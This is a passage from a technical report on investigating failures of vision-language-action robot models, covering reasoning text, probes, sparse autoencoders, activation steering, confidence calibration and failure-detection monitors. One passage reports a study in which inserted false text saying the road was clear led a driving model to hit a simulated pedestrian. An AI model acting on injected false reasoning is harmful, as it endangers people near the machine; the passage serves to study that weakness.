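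Text can help with debugging even when it is not fully faithful. If a robot repeatedly generates "the drawer is closed" in front of an open drawer, an engineer can start by investigating that error. Training may also strengthen the link between text and action. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo R1 than in version 1.5, whose developers used reinforcement learning to align text and action. Version 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data, which may account for some of the difference.

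A stronger link between stated reasoning and action also lets mistakes in the text affect how the car drives. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text stating that the road was clear, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a simulated pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials. Without the insertion, it always stopped. It still braked for a stopped car filling the lane, despite the false text.

The most important objection for accountability is that a fluent false reason can end an investigation too early. It is fairly easy to notice when a reason contradicts the movement, as in one of Foutter and colleagues' edited scenes, where a model generated text about slowing down for a cyclist but a path that sped up. A plausible false reason that fits the movement is more dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to look further. After the collision, "The path to the plate is clear" would suggest that the robot failed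 to see the glass, and the operator might retrain the vision encoder when the fault was in the action head.

An investigator should therefore treat the sentence as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the action head with the saved image, features and random numbers, first with the original text, then with a paraphrase, and then with "The glass is in the way". If only the last version moves the arm's path away from the glass, the original sentence probably contributed to the collision. If the path stays the same, the investigator has to look for the cause in the other inputs or in the activity inside the network.

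## Can the model's internal activity explain its action?

For every image a VLA processes, each layer computes arrays of numbers called activations. The features the cloud sends to the robot are the activations at the point where the designers split the model. Activations are better evidence than generated text in one respect, because the model computes the movement from them. But nobody can interpret them directly, and an activation that changes with the glass's position may have no effect on the arm.

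### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that predicts a property of the scene from activations. Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, which are (1, 4) or (2, 5) when the glass is left of the plate and (4, 1) or (5, 3) when it is on the right. The first number minus the second is negative for left and positive for right, so this difference works as a probe. If the activation that led to the collision was (2, 4), the difference is −2, so the probe predicts that the glass is on the left, where it used to be.

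Real layers are harder to read because a network represents more properties than a layer has numbers. It spreads each property over many numbers, and each number contributes to many properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts an activation x into a longer list of values α, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

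x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Each u is a fixed pattern of activation, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second keeps most values at zero. Many papers call the patterns "features", but "units" avoids confusion with the features sent over a network link.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with six units for a robot about to pick up a bowl. The units for "arm approaching the bowl" (0.8), "gripper closing next" (1.2) and "arm going down next" (0.5) are active, while those for "gripper near the bowl", "bowl grasped" and "bowl lifted" are at zero. The gripper is about to close although the model does not yet represent it as near the bowl, which suggests a premature decision to close rather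 than a misjudged position.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model runs and watch how the robot moves. For example, they can set the activation for "arm going down next" to a high value and see whether the arm goes down. They can also set a unit to zero or copy in activations from another run (activation patching).

A probe or an SAE may find information that later layers don't use, so only an intervention supports a causal claim. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, four models still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials. On a real robot, the two models they tested did so in 80.8 and 94.2 per cent. Yet probes on those two models identified the newly named object almost perfectly.

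The probes used activations at the words of the instruction, which include the object's name. They may therefore have detected little more than that name, without any link to the object in the image.

### Steering a robot from the inside

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) calculated which words each neuron's output made more likely. They then grouped neurons around ideas such as "fast" and "slow" and fixed each group's activations at a high value. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 28 per cent farther on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" one.

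They also tested a real arm with π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, using ten runs per condition. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the slowest predicted movements, while the "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. Random neurons had hardly any effect, so the choice of neurons mattered. In the speed test, the arm executed only the unmodified model's movements, so the speed result applies to predicted rather than observed motion.

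A single neuron or pattern poorly represents something like position, which varies in several dimensions. An ordinary SAE may need several units, each covering part of the range. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives each unit three coordinates, so that one unit can represent, for instance, the gripper's position. The researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket, then edited the activations at the noun to redirect it to another object. In 60 trials, the robot chose the second object every time and completed the task in 93.3 per cent. With ordinary SAE units, the rates were 88.3 and 75.0 per cent. However, the ordinary units did better when the researchers edited image tokens and applied the same edits to new scenes.

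Steering experiments also test whether a unit has the effect its label suggests. Ahmed and colleagues keep a label only if it is correct at least 90 per cent of the time the unit is active, including in recordings they did not use to choose it. When a labelled unit in OpenVLA was forced to a high value, the arm moved in the named direction in at least 92 per cent of steps for 12 of 14 directions. But in π0.5, forcing the unit labelled for movement along +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. The label correctly described when the unit was active, but an investigator who relied on it would have predicted the opposite effect.

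### Is the fault in the backbone or the action head?

VLAs that perform a task reliably often fail when somebody moves an object a few centimetres. To find out why, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded the action head's activations during one task and copied them into a run of another. In simulation, π0.5 then moved as it had in the first task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. Random changes of the same size to the activations did no better than chance. On a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after recording, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

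Grant and colleagues conclude that the action head produces movements tied to fixed coordinates. But at every step they replaced the activations in the last two of its 18 layers with copied ones, which left little computation to adapt the movement to the new scene. Without the copied activations, the same robot went to the object's new position. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) also describes a model that followed a displaced object after choosing the wrong target. The copied activations carry a location, but in normal operation the robot can still respond to what its camera shows.

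The same paper argues that the fault lies in the action pathway, because probes recovered information with over 99 per cent accuracy. But those probes identified the category of prompt, such as correct or empty, not the object's position. They therefore cannot rule out the possibility that fine-tuning had damaged the vision encoder.

Another experiment in the paper gives stronger evidence about the backbone. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words, and π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes. When they added a single pattern to an early layer of the backbone, it completed the task in 113. With a random pattern of the same size, it completed the task in 6. Similar edits worked in four of the five types of VLA they tested, so in those models the backbone's representation of the goal influences what the robot does.

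Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested the two parts by switching off one SAE unit at a time. Their software finds turning points in the gripper's path and groups them into recurring events, such as grasps and releases. It then ranks units by how sharply their activity changes at those events. These are the average success rates in simulation:

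| Part of the model | No change | Event-related unit off | Random unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action head, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The backbone's activity may be important despite the small drop, because the same information may be spread over many units, so that losing one matters little. The pattern that Grant and colleagues added, by contrast, had a large effect. The action head's collapse is hard to interpret because switching off units that were simply very active throughout the task had the same effect as switching off event-related ones. Switching off a unit chosen for one task also harmed other tasks about as much, which suggests that the robot needs these units for every task, so they do not explain why it hit one glass.

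The SAE for OpenVLA's last layer reproduced 99.5 per cent of the variation in the activations, but when Jin and colleagues ran the robot on the reproduced activations, its success rate fell from 68.0 to 34.8 per cent. An explanation based on the SAE's units may therefore leave out the part of the activity that determined the movement.

### The glass and the split model

Suppose the robot that hit the glass combines an old cloud feature with its own current image, as CloudEdgeVLA does. A probe on the cloud feature finds the glass left of the plate, which is correct for frame 0, so the backbone processed its image properly. The action head may still have misused the feature. Finding the glass's new position in the robot's own features would not rule out the old cloud feature as the cause of the collision, because it may have outweighed the current image.

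Signs of failure can also appear in both the vision features and the action head's activations. *FailPatch* (2026) reports probes that distinguish a failing robot from the same robot shortly before the failure. Their balanced accuracy was 73 per cent with vision features and 74 per cent with the action head's activations, where chance is 50 per cent. Scores this close don't show where the fault began.

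An investigator can learn more by rerunning the action head with changed inputs. The first run could replace the old cloud feature with one recomputed from a recent frame. The second could keep the old cloud feature but strengthen the units in the robot's own features that represent the glass's new position. If only the first change moves the path away from the glass, the old cloud feature is the likelier cause. If it takes both changes to move the path, repairing either machine alone would not have prevented the collision.

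The decision log already identifies what is needed for these runs. Examining the backbone requires its internal activations, which are much larger. For a backbone like π0's, with 18 layers, 800 tokens and 2,048 16-bit numbers per token, one prediction produces about 59 megabytes of activations. At five predictions a second, that is roughly a terabyte an hour. Saving the inputs and recomputing the activations after an incident is more practical, although rounding may make the cloud's results differ slightly from the originals.

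The investigator also has to choose the right activations to probe. In π0.5, as in π0, the action head uses the backbone's stored intermediate results, and the software discards the backbone's final output. A probe on that output would examine numbers that never reached the action head.

Compression can also mislead an investigator. If they recompute the activations from the full saved frame instead of the tokens the robot sent, they may find evidence of a glass that was missing from those tokens and wrongly blame the cloud model for ignoring it.

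Averaging activations over all tokens would save space, but it can lose important information. Grant and colleagues restored the missing goal in X-VLA, another model, in 50 of 90 episodes by editing each token separately, but in only 14 when they averaged the edit over the tokens.

Access to the model's internal activity is likely to be uneven. A robot's operator may be able to run the action head and copy the features that arrive from the cloud, but recomputing or changing the backbone's activations requires its parameters. Usually only the model's developer or the cloud host has these, and their own conduct may be in question. Labelling the activations also requires many recorded runs, which researchers use to train probes and SAEs. Without the parameters, those recordings and the software for changing activations, an outside expert would have to rely on the company's analysis.

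### From general findings to one accident

Most of these studies establish what tends to happen over many runs. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, argues that an accident investigation asks a different question, namely which components caused this particular failure. A toy robot illustrates the difficulty. It drives at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away, and an incident occurs if it comes within 0.3 metres. Its acceleration is

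a = −2h(1 − s) + g

Here h is 1 when the robot detects a person, which should trigger braking. The suppressor s is stuck at 1 and blocks the brakes. The drive g is zero at full speed but speeds the robot up again whenever it slows down. The robot comes too close to the person after 1.7 seconds.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe for a hazard | The robot has detected the person |
| Set s to 0 for the first step | The incident happens 0.1 seconds later |
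| Set s to 0 throughout | The robot slows to 0.5 metres per second, and the incident happens at 3.3 seconds |
| Set s to 0 throughout and hold g at 0 | No incident |

The suppressor caused the incident, but only the last test shows this, because the drive acts as a backup that would have caused an incident anyway. Ko assigns the suppressor a responsibility of 1/2 because an investigator must change one component and hold one other fixed before the outcome changes. With ten backups, its responsibility would be 1/11. These fractions depend on what counts as one component, and they measure causal influence, not legal blame.

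The decisive test also has a weakness, because it holds the drive at zero while the robot slows down, a combination the model would never produce. Ko also assumes a simulator that can repeat the incident exactly, and has not tried the method on a real VLA, where the search for backups could involve millions of units. Until somebody tries it on one, a company could run several reasonable tests and present the one that blames another company's component. This would be harder if the parties agreed on the tests before seeing the results.

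Results from one model may not carry over to another either. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) patched activations in two action heads and found that the models differed in how sensitive they were to changes in wording. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks. Developers would therefore have to recheck the neurons' labels after each update.

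Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a language model could diagnose individual failures from a record of which labelled units were active. Most of its short diagnoses were wrong. It named the correct type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and about a third of π0.5 cases. On a real robot placing a pot and a lid on a stove, it was right in three of eight cases. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to missing labels, because the labelled units did not cover every stage at which a task could fail, so adding more labels might help.

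### Better uses for imperfect labels

A unit's label can be useful even if it doesn't prove what caused an action. Ahmed and colleagues also use their units as a live monitor, which can raise an alarm even when the diagnosis is wrong. After an incident, an engineer can use the record of the units' activity to choose what to test first. If "gripper closing next" became active while "gripper near the bowl" stayed at zero, the engineer could try delaying the closure in a simulator before spending weeks retraining the vision encoder.

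Units can also help trace behaviour to training data. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes a unit in π0.5 that becomes active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers found the moments in the training recordings that activated the unit, which made up 1.38 per cent of the training tokens, and retrained the model so that it would not learn from them. They then manually closed the gripper too early and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this delay, but it grew at least fourfold after the retraining. The robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials. Developers can use this method to find which recordings taught a robot a dangerous habit, then check the answer by retraining.

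Ko suggests testing the methods by planting faults with known causes and backups in a model. For a distributed VLA, a developer could plant some faults in the cloud backbone and others in the robot's action head, then ask investigators who do not know the answer to find them. If the planted faults resemble natural ones, the investigators' success rate would help an insurer or a court decide how much weight to give such an analysis.

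## How far can a reported confidence be trusted?

The decision log lists a confidence of 0.93 for the movement that hit the glass. The collision alone does not prove this number wrong, because a robot that succeeds in 93 per cent of such cases still fails in the other 7 per cent. To check the number, an investigator needs many trials with similar reported confidences and must know which event the number was supposed to predict.

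### Calibration and its measures

A robot's confidence is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of success at every level:

P(success | confidence = c) = c

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts trials into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of trials. Suppose a robot reports 0.9 in ten trials and 0.6 in ten others, and succeeds six times in each group:

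ECE = (10/20) × |0.9 − 0.6| + (10/20) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the first group, each success adds 0.01 and each failure adds 0.81. In the second, each success adds 0.16 and each failure adds 0.36. The total over the 20 trials is 5.7, so the Brier score is 5.7 / 20 = 0.285. Lower is better for both measures.

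If the robot had reported 0.6 every time, its ECE would have been zero. Its Brier score would still have been 0.24, and the reports would have been useless for picking out the trials that failed. A third measure, AUROC, shows how well reported confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Both sets of reports in this example score 0.5, because failures were as common at 0.9 as at 0.6.

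Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, ran into the same problem with π0.5 on LIBERO. They compared their own method with a simple statistical predictor (logistic regression) and with a constant equal to the success rate in earlier trials:

| Source of the confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
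| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

A buyer who compared only calibration errors would choose the constant.

### The next movement and the whole task

OpenVLA generates seven tokens per movement, six for the arm's motion and one for the gripper, and computes a probability for each. The average of these probabilities is easy to log as a confidence, but it concerns the next movement, while an operator usually wants to know whether the task will succeed.

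The probability a model assigns to an action can be lower or higher than the task's probability of success. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that moves with nothing in its grip, so it does not matter whether the gripper is open or closed. If the human demonstrators opened and closed it at random, a model that imitates them perfectly will assign a low probability to either choice, yet the task is no less likely to succeed. Conversely, once a glass has broken, the model may assign a high probability to pulling the arm back, although the task has already failed.

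Token probabilities can also be far too high for the immediate action. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 placed pieces according to a partner's instructions with an average confidence of 0.973, but only 53 per cent of its 554 placements were correct. Temperature scaling, which makes all the probabilities less extreme by the same factor, cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. The AUROC fell slightly, from 0.644 to 0.623, so the correction lowered average confidence without making wrong placements easier to spot.

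### Token probabilities in 11,000 simulated trials

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested how well token probabilities predict the success of a whole task. They ran OpenVLA and three other token-based models on four sets of LIBERO tasks, and 8-bit and 4-bit versions of OpenVLA on three of those sets. Each of the 22 combinations of model and task set had 500 simulated trials. In most comparisons they used the model's confidence before its first movement, when a warning is most useful.

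Calibration varied widely across models and tasks. OpenVLA's ECE was 0.060 on the Object tasks, where it succeeded in 88.0 per cent of trials, but 0.381 on the long tasks, where it succeeded in 53.2 per cent. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2 per cent of the Spatial trials and still had an ECE of 0.162. Most of that error must be underconfidence, since a model that succeeds so often has little room to be overconfident. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on tasks where they succeeded more often, while UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. Zollo and Zemel suspect that this is because UniVLA's and NORA's tokens encode compressed movements instead of single dimensions.

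Replacing every confidence in a combination with that combination's average generally changed the Brier scores little, which suggests that the confidences reported before the first movement carried little information about individual trials.

For OpenVLA and UniVLA, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the task, when the gap in confidence between successful and failed trials was usually widest. It then levelled off or got worse. Late in a failed trial, the model may still assign high probabilities to its next movements even though it can no longer complete the task. Averaging all the confidences so far in a trial lowered the Brier score but generally raised the ECE, because the average stayed high in trials that were almost certain to fail.

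In one trial, the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. Its confidence dropped sharply between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through, before it knocked the bottle over. In another, its confidence dropped during a grasp, but it succeeded anyway. Zollo and Zemel calculated the percentages from the length of each finished trial, so a real robot would also have to estimate how far through the task it is.

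### Two simple corrections

Rewording an instruction can change the token probabilities even when the meaning stays the same. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 rephrasings of each instruction and averaged the confidence across them, while the robot still acted on the original wording. Averaging cut OpenVLA's ECE by about 40 per cent on the Spatial and Object tasks and by 24 per cent on the Goal tasks. It helped the other models much less, and MolmoAct's ECE rose slightly. OpenVLA's Brier scores fell by only 3 to 4 per cent, so most of the gain was in the overall level of confidence.

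The rephrasings often changed the predicted movement as well. Only 10 to 43 per cent of them produced exactly the same first movement as the original, not counting the gripper, though the differences were mostly small. The averaged confidence is therefore partly about movements the robot never makes. It also takes longer to compute. Huang and colleagues measured 713 milliseconds per report, compared with 65 for their own method, although a server with spare capacity could process the rephrasings in parallel.

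The other correction, Platt scaling, replaces a confidence c with σ(αc + β), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Engineers choose α and β so that the new values fit a set of trials with known results. Like the first correction, it does not change how the robot moves. Zollo and Zemel found that the ECE of some movement dimensions was up to twice that of others, perhaps because the gripper opens or closes in nearly every demonstration while a large wrist rotation is rare. They therefore fitted a separate α and β for each dimension before averaging, which consistently beat a single correction, by almost 20 per cent in some cases.

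### Training a confidence on outcomes

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a small network to estimate the probability of success from all the token probabilities so far. Suppose it estimates 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 during a trial that fails. Ordinary training compares each estimate with the outcome, 0 for failure, so it penalises the 0.8 heavily, even if the robot did have a good chance at that point and a person moved the glass afterwards.

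Temporal-difference training compares each estimate with the next one, and only the last with the outcome y:

(f₁ − f₂)² + (f₂ − f₃)² + (f₃ − y)²

The early estimate moves towards 0.5 instead of 0. Since the later estimates draw on many trials, one unlucky ending affects the early ones less. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also prove that the estimate with the best possible Brier score at each step is the expected future reward, which existing reinforcement learning methods can estimate.

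They tested this on tasks that the network had not seen in training. These are the Brier scores:

| Robot and model | Average token probability | Network, ordinary training | Network, temporal-difference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, OpenVLA | 0.364 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| Real WidowX arm, OpenVLA | 0.282 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| Real Franka arm, π0-FAST | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

The Franka data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, and a constant report of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The trained network scored only a little better. A predictor trained in simulation scored 0.413 on the WidowX arm, much worse than a constant report of 0.5 would have. A company that installs the same model on a different robot therefore has to collect new outcome data.

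The method has a clear advantage for a distributed VLA because it needs only token probabilities. A robot's operator could use it with a cloud model whose internal activity is secret, as long as the host returns those probabilities.

In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) retrained OpenVLA to make its token probabilities higher in successful trials than in failed ones at about the same stage. The AUROC of the lowest of the seven probabilities rose from 0.45, no better than guessing, to 0.73. But the retraining also changed the robot's movements, and its average success fell from 58 to 55 out of 100 test trials. A simple predictor that left the model unchanged reached an AUROC of 0.64, and Godwin's data were not enough to show that retraining was better. Godwin did not test calibration, so a higher probability from the retrained model means that success is more likely, but we can't tell from it how likely.

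Huang and colleagues also leave the VLA unchanged. Their method, VLAConf, measures how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity at the same stage of successful demonstrations, then applies Platt scaling. In 151 trials with a real arm, its Brier scores were 0.053 for putting a cup on a table, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Reporting each task's actual success rate every time would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. The comparison is harsh because nobody knew those rates in advance, but it suggests that the reported confidences added little to knowing how hard each task was.

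### Ambiguous tasks and unfamiliar inputs

Models such as π0 output continuous movements and have no token probabilities. One substitute is to generate several chunks from different random numbers and measure how much they differ. But an arm can often pass a glass safely on either side, and the chunks will then differ even though each is fine. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more demonstrations will not remove it because both paths are correct. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, such as a lack of transparent glasses, and suitable demonstrations reduce it. *LM-X* (2026) points out that variation between samples is not enough on its own to distinguish several valid actions from unpredictable control.

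Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure the epistemic part by comparing two copies of a model, fine-tuned on the same data in different random orders. On each pass, a flow-matching model computes a velocity, which is the change to make to every number in the unfinished chunk. The score averages the squared differences between the two copies' velocities over all passes:

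average of s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

Here s runs from 0 (pure random numbers) to 1 (a finished chunk), and a disagreement at s = 0.9 counts nine times as much as one at s = 0.5. If both copies have learned that the arm can pass on either side, their velocities will be similar and the score will stay low.

Across three models, tasks with higher scores tended to have lower success rates, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Römer and colleagues call this calibration, but the score is not a probability, and converting it into a chance of failure requires a further step such as Platt scaling. The score predicted failure with a balanced accuracy of 72 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the best alternative. On a real robot, the second copy added 89 milliseconds to each prediction.

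A second copy of a large VLA also needs memory and training. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid this by making small random changes to some of the model's parameters. They run the original and four altered versions with the same starting random numbers and measure how much the predicted movements vary. In 6,000 simulated trials with changed positions, surroundings or objects, this method detected π0.5's failures with an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for varying the random numbers instead.

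The strength of the changes has to suit the robot. Lee and Har used 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a real arm, where 0.3 reduced the AUROC to 0.400, worse than guessing. They used the same green cup to train the real arm and to choose the strength in trials. In the final test, with a black cup, their method scored 0.862, but a detector that measured only the unfamiliarity of the model's internal activity scored 0.948.

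A robot can succeed in a scene it has never encountered, so unfamiliarity is not always a good guide to failure. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, the disagreement score raised no alarm in 81 per cent of successful trials, compared with 58 and 54 per cent for two detectors of unfamiliar observations.

It can still help to know which input is unfamiliar. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, compare the model's internal activity with its activity on the training demonstrations. With a single demonstration at distance d, their score is approximately

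u = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets the scale of distance. The score is 0 for an identical input, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at twice that distance. Separate scores for each camera, the instruction and the robot's joint positions can indicate, for instance, that the instruction is familiar and the camera image is not. The method needs only one copy of the model, and computing a score was up to about 50 times faster than comparing two copies.

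### Whose confidence, and about which image?

The 0.93 in the glass log could have come from either machine. If the cloud backbone computed it together with the feature for D7, it was based on frame 0, in which the path was clear, and may have been a reasonable estimate for that scene. If the action head computed it at 400 milliseconds, it was also based on frame 350, which showed the glass in its new place, and would be much harder to defend.

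A confidence computed from an old image cannot reflect the image's age unless the software supplies that age separately. In delay tests by Peng and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 10.6 per cent of trials when images were up to ten steps late. If its confidence had still averaged 0.98, which would be about right for fresh images, the calibration error would have been about 0.87.

Compression raises the same problem. ComVLA's success rate dropped steeply when the robot sent 16 image tokens instead of 32. The reported confidence might fall too, since the model receives a different input, but neither Zollo and Zemel nor Huang and colleagues tested missing tokens or late images. Huang and colleagues did refit their Platt scaling for each set of altered LIBERO tasks, which suggests that a robot company could calibrate separately for good and bad connections, using data from each.

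Compressing the model has less predictable effects. In Zollo and Zemel's tests, storing OpenVLA's parameters as 4-bit numbers worsened calibration on the Object tasks, raising the ECE from 0.060 to 0.091, but improved it on the Spatial tasks, lowering the ECE from 0.088 to 0.067. If a cloud host switches to a smaller version, a customer's earlier calibration may therefore no longer hold, and the error could rise or fall. This can also happen when a small model on the robot takes over from a large one on a server, because the same reported confidence may correspond to very different success rates in the two models.

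### Combining two confidences

Suppose a cloud planner reports a 0.9 chance that it has chosen the right step, and the VLA reports a 0.8 chance that it will carry out the movement properly. The task succeeds only if both happen. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Without that assumption, it can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8.

In 100 trials, the planner would fail in 10 and the VLA in 20. If they never fail in the same trial, 30 trials fail and 70 succeed. If the VLA fails whenever the planner does, 20 fail and 80 succeed. The planner and VLA often use the same camera, so a dark room or a dirty lens may cause both to fail in the same trial and raise the overall success rate towards 0.8.

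The product, 0.72, is also exact if 0.8 is the VLA's success rate in trials where the planner chose the right step, whether or not the failures are independent. Developers should therefore document which trials each number refers to. The range of possible joint success rates widens quickly with more components. Five components at 0.95 each could have a joint success rate anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95.

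All of this assumes that each number is calibrated. It is safer to calibrate one confidence for the whole system, using complete trials with the planner, the network and the VLA all running. That takes many trials, since even 100 would leave a margin of about nine percentage points either way around a success rate of 72 per cent.

### What a usable report contains

For the movement that hit the glass, a more useful entry than "0.93" might look like this:

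| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event predicted | The arm lifts the plate and touches nothing else |
| Time horizon | Within 20 seconds |
| Source | Action head 1.4, backbone 3.2, 32 tokens of 8-bit numbers |
| Age of inputs | Cloud image 400 ms, robot image 50 ms |
| Calibration data | 50 trials with reports of 0.90 to 0.95, of which 46 succeeded. No cloud image older than 200 ms |
| Operator's display | "Succeeded in 46 of 50 similar trials. Camera data older than tested." |

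The event needs careful wording because a test may count a trial as successful once the plate has been lifted, even if the arm broke a glass on the way. The time horizon matters because many tests count a task as failed when it runs past a time limit, so a longer limit can raise the success rate even if the robot hasn't changed. With 46 successes in 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81 to 97 per cent. The most important item here is the age of the cloud image, which lies outside the calibration data. The software could detect this automatically and withhold the reported confidence.

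Few experiments cover robots that report a confidence, so it is less clear how operators would respond to such a display. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), people worked with a robot that assessed whether locations were safe to enter. Some versions added a confidence level or sensor readings, and others gave no explanation. When the robot had a faulty camera, people who received better explanations tended to make better decisions. People rated the more capable robot more highly, but did not necessarily perform better given its ability. Favourable ratings of a display are therefore weak evidence that it helps.

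Experience with a system also affects how people treat the confidence it reports. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a survey by Yu and colleagues in which trust tended to grow with use if a system was at least 70 per cent accurate, and to fall if it was less accurate. An operator who has watched a robot succeed for weeks may therefore overlook a warning about old camera data. A company could test for this by adapting the questions in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, where participants separately rated how confident the AI seemed and how likely it was to be correct, and chose what they would do next. Asking about the next action is useful because an operator who reads a confidence of 0.93 correctly may still let the arm continue when it should stop.

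## Can a monitor detect that the robot is about to fail?

A logged confidence of 0.93 can help protect the glass only if some software acts on it while the arm is moving. A failure detector scores a running task at every step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The robot can then stop, back up or ask for help. Unlike a calibrated confidence, the score doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it is higher in runs that are going to fail.

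### From activations to a score

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that reads the VLA's final-layer activations, just before the model turns them into action tokens or, in models like π0, into velocities. One version passes the activations e through a small network g at each step and adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

The function σ makes every term positive, so the score can only rise, and it rises fastest in runs with many suspicious steps. Another version uses an LSTM, a small network that retains information from earlier steps. Both versions typically train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond to each prediction.

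Training requires both successful and failed runs, but each run needs only one label. The network learns to give high scores throughout the failed runs and low scores throughout the successful ones.

Robots often receive tasks that the failure detector wasn't trained on, so Gu and colleagues tested their detector on tasks held out of its training data. In simulation, with OpenVLA and several versions of π0, its AUROC on unseen tasks averaged 0.78. The best alternative, which measured how close the model's activations were to those from earlier successes and failures, reached 0.74, and token probabilities reached at most 0.62. On a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, the detector scored 0.87 on new runs of familiar tasks but only 0.64 on unseen tasks. The researchers suspect that the real failures were too varied to share a pattern.

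Tests of failure detectors can be misleadingly easy. In LIBERO, a successful run ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues to the time limit, so a detector that measured only how long each run lasted would separate the two perfectly. Gu and colleagues therefore compared all runs of a task at the point when the shortest one ended.

### Setting the threshold

Gu and colleagues set the alarm threshold with functional conformal prediction, which derives it from the scores of successful runs. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same method and describe the calculation step by step. They divide the successful runs into two groups. The first group provides the average score μ and the usual spread w at each moment of the task. For each run in the second group, the software finds the largest value of

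(sₜ − μₜ) / wₜ

over the whole run, which is the furthest the run rose above the average, measured in spreads.

Suppose the second group has nine runs, with largest values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0, and the operator accepts false alarms in 20 per cent of successful runs. If a tenth successful run resembles the other nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has a two in ten chance of exceeding the eighth value, 1.4. The threshold at each moment is the average plus 1.4 spreads:

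| Moment | Average score | Spread | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the plate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Closing the gripper | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Lifting the plate | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

A score of 0.35 would raise an alarm during the approach but not while the gripper closes, when even successful runs score higher.

The method guarantees that, at most, 20 per cent of successful runs will trigger an alarm at any point. It does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch, and even a detector that produced random scores would meet this guarantee. The 20 per cent limit is an average over possible calibration sets, so nine unusually smooth runs could produce a threshold that is too low. A stricter limit requires more data, with at least 19 runs in the second group for a limit of 5 per cent.

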